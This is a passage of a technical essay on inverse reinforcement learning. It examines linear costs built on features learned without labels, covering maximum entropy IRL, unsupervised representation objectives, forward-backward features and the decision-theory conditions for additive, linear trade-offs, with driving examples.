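# Linear cost functions on features learned without labels: what they assume about an expert's trade-offs

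## Inferring a cost from an expert's behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a numerical score for outcomes, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. In IRL, the algorithm is given behaviour, such as a person's driving, and searches for a score under which that behaviour would be close to the best available. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem for optimal behaviour, and the encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* loosens this to "nearly" optimal. The person or program that supplies the behaviour is the expert. The score is a reward if the agent maximises it and a cost if the agent minimises it. One is the negative of the other, so the choice between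 them doesn't affect the theory.

Behavioural cloning copies an expert's actions without inferring a cost. It treats each situation as an input and the expert's action as the right answer, then fits a predictor. Parr's (2024) lecture slides, *Learning From Observing Behavior*, list simplicity as an advantage and lack of robustness as a disadvantage. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, describe how errors compound. A small error takes the copy slightly off the expert's path, into situations that the training data did not cover, where it makes further errors. An agent that has the expert's cost can instead plan again from wherever it ends up, provided that it knows, or can find out by trial, how the world responds to its actions.

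### States, observations and policies

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the agent's action. Each state fully describes the situation at one moment. A policy, written π, assigns a probability to each action in each state. Following a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that occurred. Each state s has a cost c(s), and the agent's goal is to keep the total cost along the trajectory low.

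The sum of costs over an endless future may be infinite. To avoid this, most authors multiply a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a cost a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same cost now. The alternative is to stop counting after a fixed number of steps. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) requires at least one of the two. A car trip ends, so its costs can be added up without discounting.

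A robot rarely has direct access to the state. It has observations, such as camera images, range readings and speedometer readings. The standard engineering approach, described by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, is to process the raw signals and combine them over time into an estimate of the state. Ho and colleagues modified a highway simulation in which the learner originally received the positions and velocities of all the cars on the road. They replaced these with what a car could sense for itself, namely range readings to the road edges and nearby cars, plus its own speed and rate of turn, gathered over five time steps into 610 numbers. Anything a driver cares about must then be computed from those numbers.

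### Many desiderata, one weighted sum

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use highway driving to explain why anyone would want to infer a cost. A driver wants to keep a safe following distance, stay away from the curb and far from pedestrians, hold a reasonable speed, perhaps favour the middle lane a little, and not change lanes too often. To automate the task by ordinary reinforcement learning, somebody has to state exactly how much each of these aims is worth relative to the others. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe that they could write those numbers down with confidence. They grant in a footnote that the objective may be easy to state in English, for instance as "personal happiness", but it is hard to express happiness as a function of the states that a driving program works with. They add that in practice people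 tweak the numbers by hand until the behaviour looks right.

Their proposal was to let a demonstration stand in for the missing numbers. It starts from a list of features, φ(s) = (φ₁(s), …, φₖ(s)). Each feature is a number that a program computes from the state, meant to measure a desideratum or part of one. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of the features. In cost form:

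c(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

This is a linear cost, and the multipliers w are its trade-off weights. Only their ratios affect the trade-off. If w₁ is three times w₂, the expert will accept up to three units of the second feature to avoid one unit of the first. The span of the features is the set of costs that some choice of weights can produce. No amount of data about the expert will exactly recover a cost outside the span.

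Much of the appeal of the linear form comes from a short calculation. The expected cost of a policy is the average, over the trajectories that the policy produces, of the discounted sum of costs. Put the weighted sum in place of c, and the weights, being constants, move outside the average:

E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

The feature expectations of a policy π, μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)], are the expected discounted totals of each feature when an agent follows π. A policy for a large problem may involve millions of action probabilities, but they affect the expected linear cost only through the k numbers in μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected cost whatever the weights are, so imitation can succeed without the true weights. The expert's μ is easy to estimate by summing the discounted features along each demonstration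 and averaging the totals.

Abbeel and Ng did this in a driving simulator. The car moved at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than everything else on the road, and the state had 15 features. Five recorded where the car was (one of three lanes, or off the road on either side), and the other ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of them drove for two minutes, sampled ten times a second, which gave 1,200 states. For a driver who avoids collisions and prefers the right lane, the position features were about 0.60 for the right lane, 0.20 for the middle, 0.13 for the left and 0.07 for the ground off the road to the right, which amount to shares of time. The simulator has no features for pedestrians or the frequency of lane changes, though both are on the list of desiderata that opens the paper.

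### What has to be linear

The cost must be linear only in the weights. A feature may be any function of the state or observation, including a nonlinear one. For example, the ten distance features in the simulator divide the distance to the nearest car into steps of one car length, with a separate weight for each step. The resulting cost can rise gently as a gap closes and then jump at the point of contact, so it can be far from linear in distance and still be a weighted sum of features. Abbeel and Ng point out that with a separate feature for every pair of state and action, every possible reward is a weighted sum of the features. However, a demonstration then provides no information about pairs that the expert never visited.

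A neural network can also compute φ. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the cost is a weighted sum of a network's outputs. The method worked better when the network was first trained as part of an autoencoder, in which one network compresses the data and another reconstructs them. This first stage needs no information about cost. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) combines handwritten and neural-network features under a single set of weights. The handwritten features keep the model interpretable, and the network, which learns from an expert's stated preferences, can capture qualities of a trajectory that the designer missed.

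*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) still uses explicit features because the resulting costs work directly with existing optimal-control solvers and because people can interpret them, which matters in the study of human movement. This interpretability comes more from the features than from the weighted sum. A reader can interpret a weight of 0.4 on "distance to the curb", but somebody would have to work out what the thirty-seventh output of a neural network measures before the same weight on it could be interpreted.

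### Three trips

A driver can make the same journey in three ways. The slow trip takes 30 minutes and involves no close passes, moments when the car comes uncomfortably near another. The middle trip takes 24 minutes with two close passes, and the fast one 20 minutes with six. The driver chooses the middle trip. Suppose that the cost is

cost = minutes + w × close passes

The weight on minutes is 1, so the cost is itself in minutes, and w is the number of minutes that the driver would give up to avoid one close pass. With w = 2 the totals are:

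| Trip | Minutes | Close passes | Cost with w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Middle | 24 | 2 | 28 |
| Fast | 20 | 6 | 32 |

If each trip always goes the same way and there is no discounting, the two middle columns are the feature expectations, and the last column is w·μ(π). Moving from the slow trip to the middle one saves six minutes and adds two close passes, which this driver weighs the same as four minutes, so the total falls by two. Moving from the middle trip to the fast one saves four more minutes but adds four close passes, equivalent to eight minutes, so the total rises by four. An IRL algorithm is given the minutes, the close passes and the driver's choice, and must infer w. A weight of 2 on close passes fits the choice, but so do other values.

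### Experts who are not quite optimal

Real drivers do not take the cheapest route every time. If the driver above took the fast trip one morning, a strict reading of optimality would rule out w = 2 altogether. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a softer model that most later work builds on. A trajectory τ has a probability that falls exponentially with its total cost:

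P(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z

Here c(τ) is the total cost of the trajectory, and Z is the sum of exp(−c) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories of equal cost are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7. For the three trips with w = 2, the model gives the middle trip 86.7%, the slow trip 11.7% and the fast trip 1.6%, so the fast trip is unlikely but no longer impossible.

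The overall size of the weights now also affects the choice probabilities. Dividing both weights by ten leaves the exchange rate between minutes and close passes unchanged, but flattens the probabilities to about 40% for the middle trip, 33% for the slow one and 27% for the fast one. The model describes an expert who nearly always picks the lowest-cost option when the weights are large, and who is close to indifferent when they are small.

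The exponential form comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many distributions over trajectories would reproduce the expert's average feature totals. The principle is to pick the most spread-out one, which adds no preference beyond what those totals require, and this distribution has the exponential form. Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make the demonstrated trajectories most probable. Because the model assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, they do not depend on where the routes branch. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths, two of which begin with the same step. Their model gives each path a probability of a third. An earlier kind of model, which assigns probabilities one action at a time, gives the lone path a half and the other two a quarter each.

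The formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiply it by the transition probabilities along the trajectory, an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Audiffren, Valko and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expression. Gleave and Toyer explain that maximising the entropy of the whole trajectory counts randomness in outcomes as well as in the agent's choices, so the model favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky results. They describe a later fix that maximises causal entropy instead, counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what it knows when it makes them.

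On the slide that introduces the model, Parr asks roughly whether it is a fair description of people, and leaves the question open. According to Gleave and Toyer, the model treats departures from the optimum as random mistakes, which lets it assign some probability to any demonstration. This is a real advantage with human data. But a driver who misjudges the same junction every morning is making a systematic mistake, and fitting the model will turn that error into a preference.

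Ziebart and colleagues built the model for taxi driving. They collected over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 drivers around Pittsburgh and assumed that the drivers were trading off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance, among other things. The model's 22 features are counts of turns and of miles by type of road, speed and number of lanes. None of them measures safety or stress, though the weight on hard left turns may serve as a proxy for stress. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route that the driver took, against 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route from road speeds alone. This gain is modest, and part of it may come from better estimates of time rather than from anything else drivers care about, because turns take time and the simpler model ignored them.

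Better prediction does not show whether the cost is right. Abbeel and Ng took the features as known and left their automatic construction to later work. When an algorithm instead learns the features from raw observations, with no labels for what matters to the expert, we need evidence on whether the set includes the right features and, if it does, whether their weights can be inferred from the expert's behaviour.

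## How features are learned from raw observations without labels

### Features built from demonstrations

The early methods listed in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), including those of Abbeel and Ng and of Ziebart and colleagues, used hand-chosen features. Later methods still needed a person to supply simple features, but an algorithm used the expert's demonstrations to combine them into more useful ones.

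In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues used an algorithm, MMPBoost, that adds features one at a time. It fits weights to its current features and plans the lowest-cost route. If those features cannot capture the expert's reasons for choosing a route, the planned route will differ from the expert's. MMPBoost then trains a classifier to distinguish places on the planned route from places on the expert's, applies it to every cell of the map, and adds the output as a new feature. With a positive weight, this feature raises the cost of the planned route and lowers the cost of the expert's. The algorithm then repeats these steps with the new feature included.

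In one test, people drew routes on an aerial photograph. The starting features were the grey level of each pixel, five blurred versions of it, and a constant. The best weighted sum of these was a nearly uniform cost map, which produced straight lines between the endpoints. The first feature that MMPBoost built was largely a road detector. Nobody had labelled the roads, but people had drawn routes along them, and MMPBoost learned the feature from those routes.

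*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) describes FIRL, an algorithm that builds features as logical conjunctions. One simulated expert is an "outlaw" driver who speeds, but not near police cars. A weighted sum of "driving fast" and "police nearby" makes speeding equally attractive whether or not the police are there. Using the conjunction "driving fast and police nearby" as a feature removes the problem. On this task, the distance between the learner's feature expectations and the expert's was 0.027 for FIRL and 0.090 for MMPBoost, which did little better than the same method without boosting (0.096). Levine and his colleagues ran this comparison themselves, though they tried to help MMPBoost by starting it from a single feature that they knew to be relevant, which reduced its distance to 0.073.

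Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, which lets the reward be any function of the supplied features but favours smooth ones. The method also learns how relevant each feature is, so two states that agree on the relevant features get similar rewards even if they differ on the others. They tested it on a grid of coloured objects, where being near one colour was good if a second colour was also near and bad otherwise. From 16 or more short demonstrations, the method learned rewards that led to behaviour as good as the true reward did.

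In all three methods, the expert's behaviour determines which features the algorithm builds or uses, so the algorithm must start again for a new expert with different concerns. The number of demonstrations also limits how much the algorithm can learn about the world, and demonstrations are usually scarcer than ordinary recordings.

### What changes without an expert

Unsupervised feature learning needs neither an expert nor a cost function. It uses a dataset of transitions (sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), each made up of an observation, the action that followed and the next observation. Any behaviour can generate these transitions, including aimless exploration. A network φ, called the encoder, turns each observation into a list of d numbers, and training adjusts φ to solve a task whose correct answers are already in the dataset. The d numbers then become the features of a linear cost, and the solutions to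 the task are not used.

*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) compares ten ways of obtaining φ, and most of the losses below follow its formulation. In these losses, s denotes a state, but for a robot it could also be a camera image or several successive images.

A weighted sum of such features may fail to represent an expert's cost for two reasons. If φ(s) and φ(s′) are equal, every choice of weights gives s and s′ the same cost, so no weights can represent an expert who assigns them different costs. Even if the features contain the necessary information, the expert's cost may not be a weighted sum of them.

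### Reconstruction

In an autoencoder, a second network f, the decoder, tries to rebuild the observation from the d numbers. Training minimises the average squared error:

E[(f(φ(s)) − s)²]

The encoder keeps what accounts for most of the difference between images, so it tends to keep things that cover many pixels, whether or not they matter to a driver. Suppose an image has 20,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and a distant child covers 40 of them, each differing from the road behind by 0.5. A decoder that paints road over the child adds 40 × 0.25 = 10 to the squared error. A sky of 8,000 pixels that comes out wrong by 0.04, which hardly anybody would notice, adds 8,000 × 0.0016 = 12.8. If the encoder can keep only one of the two, the loss is lower when it keeps the sky. How often this happens depends on the network and on d, since an encoder with enough capacity can keep both.

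Perfect reconstruction does not guarantee useful features either. In one of Touati and colleagues' environments, an agent moves through a maze and the state is its position (x, y). An autoencoder can reconstruct this state perfectly by passing the two numbers through unchanged. But every weighted sum ax + by slopes in a single direction across the maze, so its best point lies at an edge. No choice of a and b will make an agent stop at a goal in the middle, even though the features contain all the information in the state.

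### Forward prediction and inverse dynamics

Forward prediction replaces the present observation with the next one:

E[(f(φ(sₜ), aₜ) − sₜ₊₁)²]

Here f receives the features and the action. If the encoder receives a few successive frames, training now encourages it to keep each car's speed, because the next frame depends on it. But the error is still a sum over pixels, so the features can omit the distant child just as easily as before. And at ten frames a second, the next image is almost the same as the current one, so the task is still mostly reconstruction.

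A variant predicts the features of the next observation instead of the observation itself:

E[(f(φ(sₜ), aₜ) − φ(sₜ₊₁))²]

The size of an object in pixels no longer matters directly, and the encoder can ignore leaves moving in the wind. However, an encoder that gives every observation the same features achieves a perfect score. To prevent this collapse, Touati and colleagues compute φ(sₜ₊₁) with a slowly updated copy of the encoder that is not trained directly on the loss. Even then, anything hard to predict adds to the error, so the encoder can lower the loss by leaving it out, whether it is the leaves or a pedestrian who may or may not step into the road.

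Inverse dynamics turns the exercise round. A network g receives the features of two successive observations and must work out which action came between them:

E[‖g(φ(sₜ), φ(sₜ₊₁)) − aₜ‖²]

Touati and colleagues describe its aim as extracting the controllable aspects of the environment. In driving, the changes in the car's speed and heading are enough to work out what the driver did with the pedals and the steering wheel. The driver's steering does not move other cars, so the encoder can leave them out without raising the loss. A car in front may cause the driver to brake, but it adds little information about the action because the deceleration of the driver's own car already shows the braking.

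This would be a serious omission for the driver who chose among three trips. Features trained on inverse dynamics may well retain speed, and so some information about trip time, but lose the close passes. The demonstrations would then show the driver turning down a trip that is four minutes faster, and nothing in the features could explain why.

### Distance in time

Another family of objectives ignores what observations look like and asks how long it takes to get from one to another. Hilbert representations, or HILP, are one example, described by Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. The target is

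‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ ≈ d(s, g)

where d(s, g) is the smallest number of steps from s to g. In a world without randomness, this number equals 1 plus the smallest number of steps from the best next state, so a learner can check its estimates against each other along recorded transitions without anyone measuring the distances.

These features retain information that changes slowly, such as which part of town the car is in. They tend to merge situations that are a step or two apart, so a comfortable gap and an alarming one may have almost the same features if they are half a second apart. The distance ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ is also the same in both directions, which is wrong for a one-way street.

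HILP uses the features in the reward (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z, which is high when a transition from s to s′ moves in the direction z. Without discounting, the rewards along a trip add up to (φ(end) − φ(start))·z, because the intermediate terms cancel. Three trips between the same two states would then earn the same total whatever z is, so no z could penalize close passes on the way. With discounting, the terms no longer cancel. Apart from a constant set by the starting state, the total is then a scaled-down discounted sum of φ·z over the states that follow, as it would be for an ordinary linear reward.

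#### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains two encoders, χ and φ, to recognise observations that belong together. In the version that Touati and colleagues tested, two observations belong together if one came shortly after the other on the same trajectory:

−E[ log( exp(cos(χ(sₜ), φ(sₜ₊ₖ))) / E[exp(cos(χ(sₜ), φ(s′)))] ) ]

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The number of steps k is random, and small values are the most likely. The denominator averages over observations s′ from the whole dataset. The loss is low when χ(sₜ) is closer to the features of an observation that came soon afterwards than to those of a random observation.

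The encoder keeps whatever helps it match frames, whether or not it matters to the expert. Two frames from the same drive share the weather and the time of day, so an encoder can match them by the light. A close pass that lasts one second does little to predict what the camera will record ten seconds later, so the encoder may leave it out. The features also depend on who was driving. Touati and colleagues show that this loss approximately breaks down the long-run transition probabilities of the policy that produced the data into their main components.

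#### Laplacian eigenfunctions

The Laplacian objective looks for features that change slowly:

E[‖φ(sₜ) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²] + λ E[(φ(s)·φ(s′))² − ‖φ(s)‖² − ‖φ(s′)‖²]

The first term penalises differences in φ between successive observations, and on its own it would make φ constant. The second term, in which s and s′ are independent samples from the data, prevents this by pushing the features to be uncorrelated and to have a mean square of 1. The solutions are eigenfunctions of the Laplacian, an operator that measures how much a function's value at a state differs from its values at neighbouring states. An eigenfunction is a function that the operator multiplies by a constant, and if the constant is small, the function varies slowly.

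Touati and colleagues use a ring of states to explain why a few such features can be enough for many goals. On a ring road with 12 junctions, numbered 0 to 11, a car can move one junction either way. The features of junction s are cos(2πs/12) and sin(2πs/12). Weights of 0 and 1 give the reward sin(2πs/12), which is 1 at junction 3, falls to 0 at junctions 0 and 6, and reaches −1 at junction 9. An agent that maximises this reward drives to junction 3 by the shorter way. Other weights move the peak to any other junction, so two features are enough for all 12 goals, and would be enough for a ring with 12,000 junctions. If the junction number were the only feature, a linear reward could peak only at 0 or 11.

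The same smoothness limits what these features can represent. The reward that sends the car to junction 3 also gives 0.87 to junctions 2 and 4. A driver who wants to reach junction 3 but regards junction 4 as dangerous has a cost outside the span of these features. In a half-hour trip, a feature that jumps during a close pass ranks behind many slower ones under the loss, so with d = 50 it may not be among those learned.

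### Successor features and forward-backward representations

The feature expectations in Abbeel and Ng's method describe a policy as a whole. Successor features apply the same idea to a particular state and action. For a policy π they are

ψ_π(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ₊₁)], starting from s with action a and following π afterwards

If the cost is w·φ, then w·ψ_π(s, a) is the expected discounted cost of taking a in s and then following π. An agent with these predictions can compare actions under any w by multiplying the predictions by w. One network can learn successor features for many policies, one for each weight vector. Touati and colleagues restate a theorem that if this training succeeds exactly and the reward lies in the span of φ, the policy for the reward's weights is optimal without further planning.

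This still requires φ to come from somewhere, such as one of the losses above. Forward-backward representations, introduced by Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, learn the features and the long-term predictions together. Their object is the successor measure M(s, a, s′), the expected discounted time that an agent will spend at s′ after taking action a in s and then following a policy π_z. In a small world this is a table with a row for each pair (s, a) and a column for each s′. The method approximates it with two networks:

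M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′)

The forward network F summarises where the agent can expect to go from s, the backward network B summarises the ways of getting to s′, and ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the data. In the 2023 version, the loss is

E[(F(sₜ, aₜ, z)·B(s′) − γ F̄(sₜ₊₁, π_z(sₜ₊₁), z)·B̄(s′))²] − 2E[F(sₜ, aₜ, z)·B(sₜ₊₁)]

in which the bars mark slowly updated copies. The squared term makes successive predictions agree, since the time the agent will spend at s′ should be γ times the time predicted from the next step onwards. The last term credits the state that the agent actually reached, and because of it, setting F and B to zero is no solution. Given a reward r, the user computes z = E[r(s)B(s)] from the data, and the policy π_z picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z.

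Touati and Ollivier prove that these policies are optimal for every reward if the approximation is exact. In a finite world, they guarantee that an exact solution exists only when d is at least about the number of state-action pairs, which is infeasible for camera images. With a smaller d, the policies are optimal only for rewards in the span of B, and the method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. They report that this compression preserves long-range behaviour but blurs rewards locally. A driver who barely tolerates a one-metre gap and refuses a half-metre gap has a cost that depends on such local detail.

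They also describe a way to make better use of a small d. If the designer knows that the reward depends on only part of the state, B can receive that part alone. For the video game Ms. Pac-Man, they gave B only the player's position. Any reward that depends only on this position is then available, linear or not, but a reward for avoiding the ghosts is not, because the ghosts move.

Di Ventura and colleagues describe this line of work as a candidate for training behaviour foundation models, which learn without rewards and can then produce policies for many costs. These costs are usually limited to linear combinations of the learned features.

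### Fitting weights on a frozen encoder

Whichever objective produced φ, the usual next step is to freeze the encoder and fit only a weight vector. If samples of the reward are available, this is ordinary linear regression:

w = argmin E[(r(s) − w·φ(s))²] = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr]

For simulated walking and running, Touati and colleagues used 50 features and 10,000 reward samples. Fitting a reward to the features takes one matrix inversion and leaves the encoder and policies unchanged. If the reward is not a linear combination of the features, the regression returns the combination with the smallest average error over the dataset. If one recorded state in 10,000 is a collision, the fit can be badly wrong about collisions and still have a small average error, unless the true reward penalizes collisions very heavily.

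Inverse reinforcement learning has demonstrations but no samples of r, so the weights must be inferred using a model of how the expert chooses. Under the maximum entropy model, the log-probability of a demonstrated trajectory τ is −w·Φ(τ) − log Z(w), where Φ(τ) is the trajectory's feature totals. With φ frozen and deterministic outcomes, this function is concave in w, so it has no false peaks, and an algorithm that keeps moving uphill will end at a best fit if one exists. Adjusting the encoder at the same time would lose this guarantee, and a handful of demonstrations would have to determine thousands or millions of network parameters instead of 50 weights.

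When the encoder is frozen, demonstrations can no longer correct the features. MMPBoost would build a new feature to explain a detour that its existing features could not. Here, the algorithm can only reweight the features it has. If one of these, perhaps traffic density, correlates with close passes, it will receive weight that should go to the close passes themselves. The learned cost function may then predict the expert well on similar roads but fail on an otherwise empty road with one reckless driver.

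### Which features are best?

Most of these objectives rest on an intuition about what will be useful later. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) instead derives the best features from the performance they lead to. An algorithm first learns φ. It then receives a randomly drawn reward, projects it onto the span of φ, and acts to maximize the projected reward. The best features give the highest average return over these random rewards.

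The answer depends only on the features' span, because mixing the features and adjusting the weights to match leaves every cost and every policy unchanged. Ollivier can therefore assume the features are uncorrelated and equal in size. To make the problem solvable, he also adds a penalty that keeps the new policy close to the reference policy that gathered the data. The results are exact only in the limit of a large penalty, and the error shrinks with the square of the penalty's size.

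Under these conditions the gain in return is proportional to a simple sum:

gain ∝ Σᵢ ‖Aᵢ‖²

Here Aᵢ is the advantage function when feature i is the whole reward. It measures how much better each action is than the reference policy's average in the same state. A constant feature contributes nothing, because no action changes it and so its advantage is zero everywhere. The best features by this criterion are those that the choice of action affects most. A feature that the agent can influence only slightly therefore ranks low even if the expert cares about it a great deal, which is a drawback for IRL users.

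The best features depend on the discount factor γ. In a deterministic world, they vary slowly from state to state when γ is near 1, because a far-sighted agent mainly needs to know which region to head for. They vary rapidly when γ is near 0, because a short-sighted agent only has to compare its immediate actions. Whoever trains the features must choose γ before any expert appears, and that choice already favours either long routes or local manoeuvres.

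Ollivier derives these results for three kinds of random reward: independent random values at every state and action, a single goal in a random place, and a scattering of good and bad spots. The best features are the same for all three. They are close to Laplacian eigenfunctions but generally not identical. With γ near 1, the two coincide if the reference policy's behaviour is reversible, meaning that in the long run it makes each transition as often as the opposite one. Reversibility fails for anything with momentum, such as a moving car, which cannot reverse its velocity in one step. Ollivier suggests that the closeness between the best features and Laplacian eigenfunctions may explain why Laplacian and forward-backward features did best in Touati and colleagues' tests. He gives no algorithm for learning the best features.

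Reinforcement learning algorithms often monitor the Bellman gap, the mismatch between a prediction of future reward and the reward received plus the discounted prediction one step later. The same paper shows that for random Gaussian or single-goal rewards, the average squared gap depends only on the number of independent features, so a developer cannot use it to tell fifty excellent features from fifty useless ones.

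A companion paper, *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025), shows that the expected tasks matter once policies may move far from the reference policy, despite the agreement among the three kinds of reward. If every task is to reach a single goal, the unchanged state is good enough, because the features need only give each goal a different code and the model can learn a separate policy for each code. The unchanged position failed in the maze because there the weighted sum itself had to serve as the reward. If the rewards instead come from a Gaussian distribution, the best features can be extremely narrow. For example, if the agent can reach any state and stay there, γ is close to 1, and only one feature is allowed, the best feature is zero everywhere except at two states, one with a large positive value and one with a large negative value. The agent then goes to whichever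 of the two has the higher reward and ignores all other states.

This remains true if the distribution favours smooth rewards, because smoothness only changes where the two states are. Ollivier treats the result as a sign that such distributions do not resemble the tasks people care about. He proposes training on a mixture of several kinds of reward, but says it is unclear how much this would help.

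He also identifies the assumption behind the standard regression. Projecting the reward onto the features and acting on the projection is optimal on average if rewards are white noise, meaning that the reward at each state is independent of the reward at every other. Drivers' costs, however, are strongly correlated across states. A gap of 2 metres is about as uncomfortable as a gap of 2.1 metres, and the same few concerns recur on every road.

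Features learned without labels therefore still embody a prior about what matters. Part of this prior comes from the loss, which may favour large objects, controllable objects or slow changes. Part comes from the data, because a dataset of cautious driving contains few close passes from which to learn a feature for them. The designer adds more by choosing γ, d and the encoder's inputs. Some methods make the prior explicit. Functional Reward Encoding, as Di Ventura and colleagues describe it, trains on a chosen mixture of goal-reaching rewards, linear rewards and rewards computed by random neural networks. A designer can at least inspect this mixture, and one who knows that the experts will be drivers could add rewards that depend on the gaps between cars.

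## What a linear cost assumes about trade-offs

Even with good features for trip time and close passes, the cost "minutes + w × close passes" makes strong assumptions about the driver. It treats every close pass as equivalent to w extra minutes, regardless of the trip's length, the number of earlier close passes, or anything else, such as how much fuel is left. It also assumes that the driver will accept any number of close passes if the trip is quick enough, and that w is the same every day. A better feature can fix many violations of these assumptions, but it may need information that the state does not contain.

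### When separate concerns add up

Weighing several aims against each other is an older problem than IRL. Keeney and Raiffa (2014), in *Tradeoffs under Certainty*, a chapter of a textbook first published in 1976, start from the fact that often no option is best on every objective. Somebody then has to decide how much of one to give up for another. An additive cost is a simple way to record such decisions:

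c = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

x₁ to xₙ are the amounts of the n desiderata, and each vᵢ can be any continuous, strictly increasing function. A cost that is linear in the amounts themselves is the special case where every vᵢ is a straight line.

Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, studied when preferences have this additive form, using a geometric result about three families of parallel straight lines in a plane. Preferences over two desiderata can be drawn on a graph with one desideratum on each axis and curves joining the combinations that a person likes equally. The preferences are additive if stretching and squeezing each axis separately can turn all these curves into parallel straight lines. A cost that is linear in the original amounts requires the curves to be straight and parallel before any stretching.

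Harvey (1987), in *Special Conditions on Tradeoffs*, restates Debreu's theorem for three or more attributes. The theorem applies to a person who ranks all outcomes consistently, always prefers more of each attribute, and never reverses a strict preference because of an arbitrarily small change. That person's preferences have an additive representation exactly when the amount of one attribute that makes up for a change in another does not depend on the levels of the rest. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, calls this property preferential independence when it holds for a pair of attributes. A driver's preferences lack it if the driver accepts four extra minutes to avoid a close pass when the trip ends with half a tank of fuel, but only one extra minute when it ends with the tank nearly empty.

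With only two desiderata there is no "rest", so the theorem needs another condition. Suppose a driver would accept the same increase in close passes to cut a trip from 30 minutes to 24 as to cut it from 24 to 20. Then 24 minutes is midway in value between 20 and 30 for this driver, and the condition requires it to stay midway whichever range of close passes is used in the comparison.

The theorem guarantees that some functions vᵢ add up correctly, but not that an analyst has chosen the right ones. Dyer and Smith (2022), in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, discuss a project in which teams first agreed on the shape of each attribute's function, and analysts then weighted and summed the functions. Smith asks whether preferential independence is enough to justify the sum. Dyer agrees that it is, but adds a caveat about functions that analysts define independently. A developer who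 freezes an encoder before any expert is involved runs a similar risk. The expert's cost may be additive across concerns but still lie outside the span of the features.

### A constant exchange rate

Debreu's conditions involve no arithmetic on the amounts, so they still hold after any rescaling that preserves order. A linear cost also requires constant exchange rates. Harvey proves that, given additivity, a desideratum's component function is linear exactly when its exchange rate with the others is the same at every starting amount. He credits Keeney and Raiffa's textbook with an earlier version of this result, which covered money and assumed that a compensating amount always exists.

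Harvey's example of a violation is a society that trades energy costs against air quality. A society that is only just willing to pay some extra cost for cleaner air would typically be more than willing if it were richer. The component function for money is then concave, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. A constant exchange rate also implies that people would pay as much to gain an improvement as they would accept to give it up. He cites studies suggesting that many people demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. But he also lists other possible causes, including attachment to the status quo and strategic answers to survey questions, so these studies alone do not show that the component functions are curved.

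Changing a feature can restore the linear form. Suppose a driver will always accept a trip up to 10% longer to avoid one close pass, so up to two extra minutes on a 20-minute trip and six on an hour's drive. No fixed weights w on minutes and close passes fit both trips, but the cost log(minutes) + 0.095 × close passes does, because adding 10% to any number raises its logarithm by about 0.095.

This repair is harder to apply in a Markov decision process, where costs add up over both time steps and features. If the cost is the logarithm of the whole trip's duration, the tenth minute must add more to it than the fiftieth, so the state has to include the time elapsed. Adding costs over time is also an assumption about preferences. Harvey shows that a weighted sum over periods is correct only if exchange rates are constant and the midpoint of any two amounts is the same in every period. Using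 γᵗ as the weights assumes a fixed discount rate as well.

### Adding up under uncertainty

When outcomes are uncertain, a linear cost also makes the expert indifferent to how good and bad outcomes combine. Keeney's theorems concern utility, a score whose average a person tries to maximise. An attribute is utility independent if preferences between gambles over it do not depend on the levels of the others. If each of two attributes is utility independent of the other, the utility must be

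u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k·k₁k₂·u₁u₂

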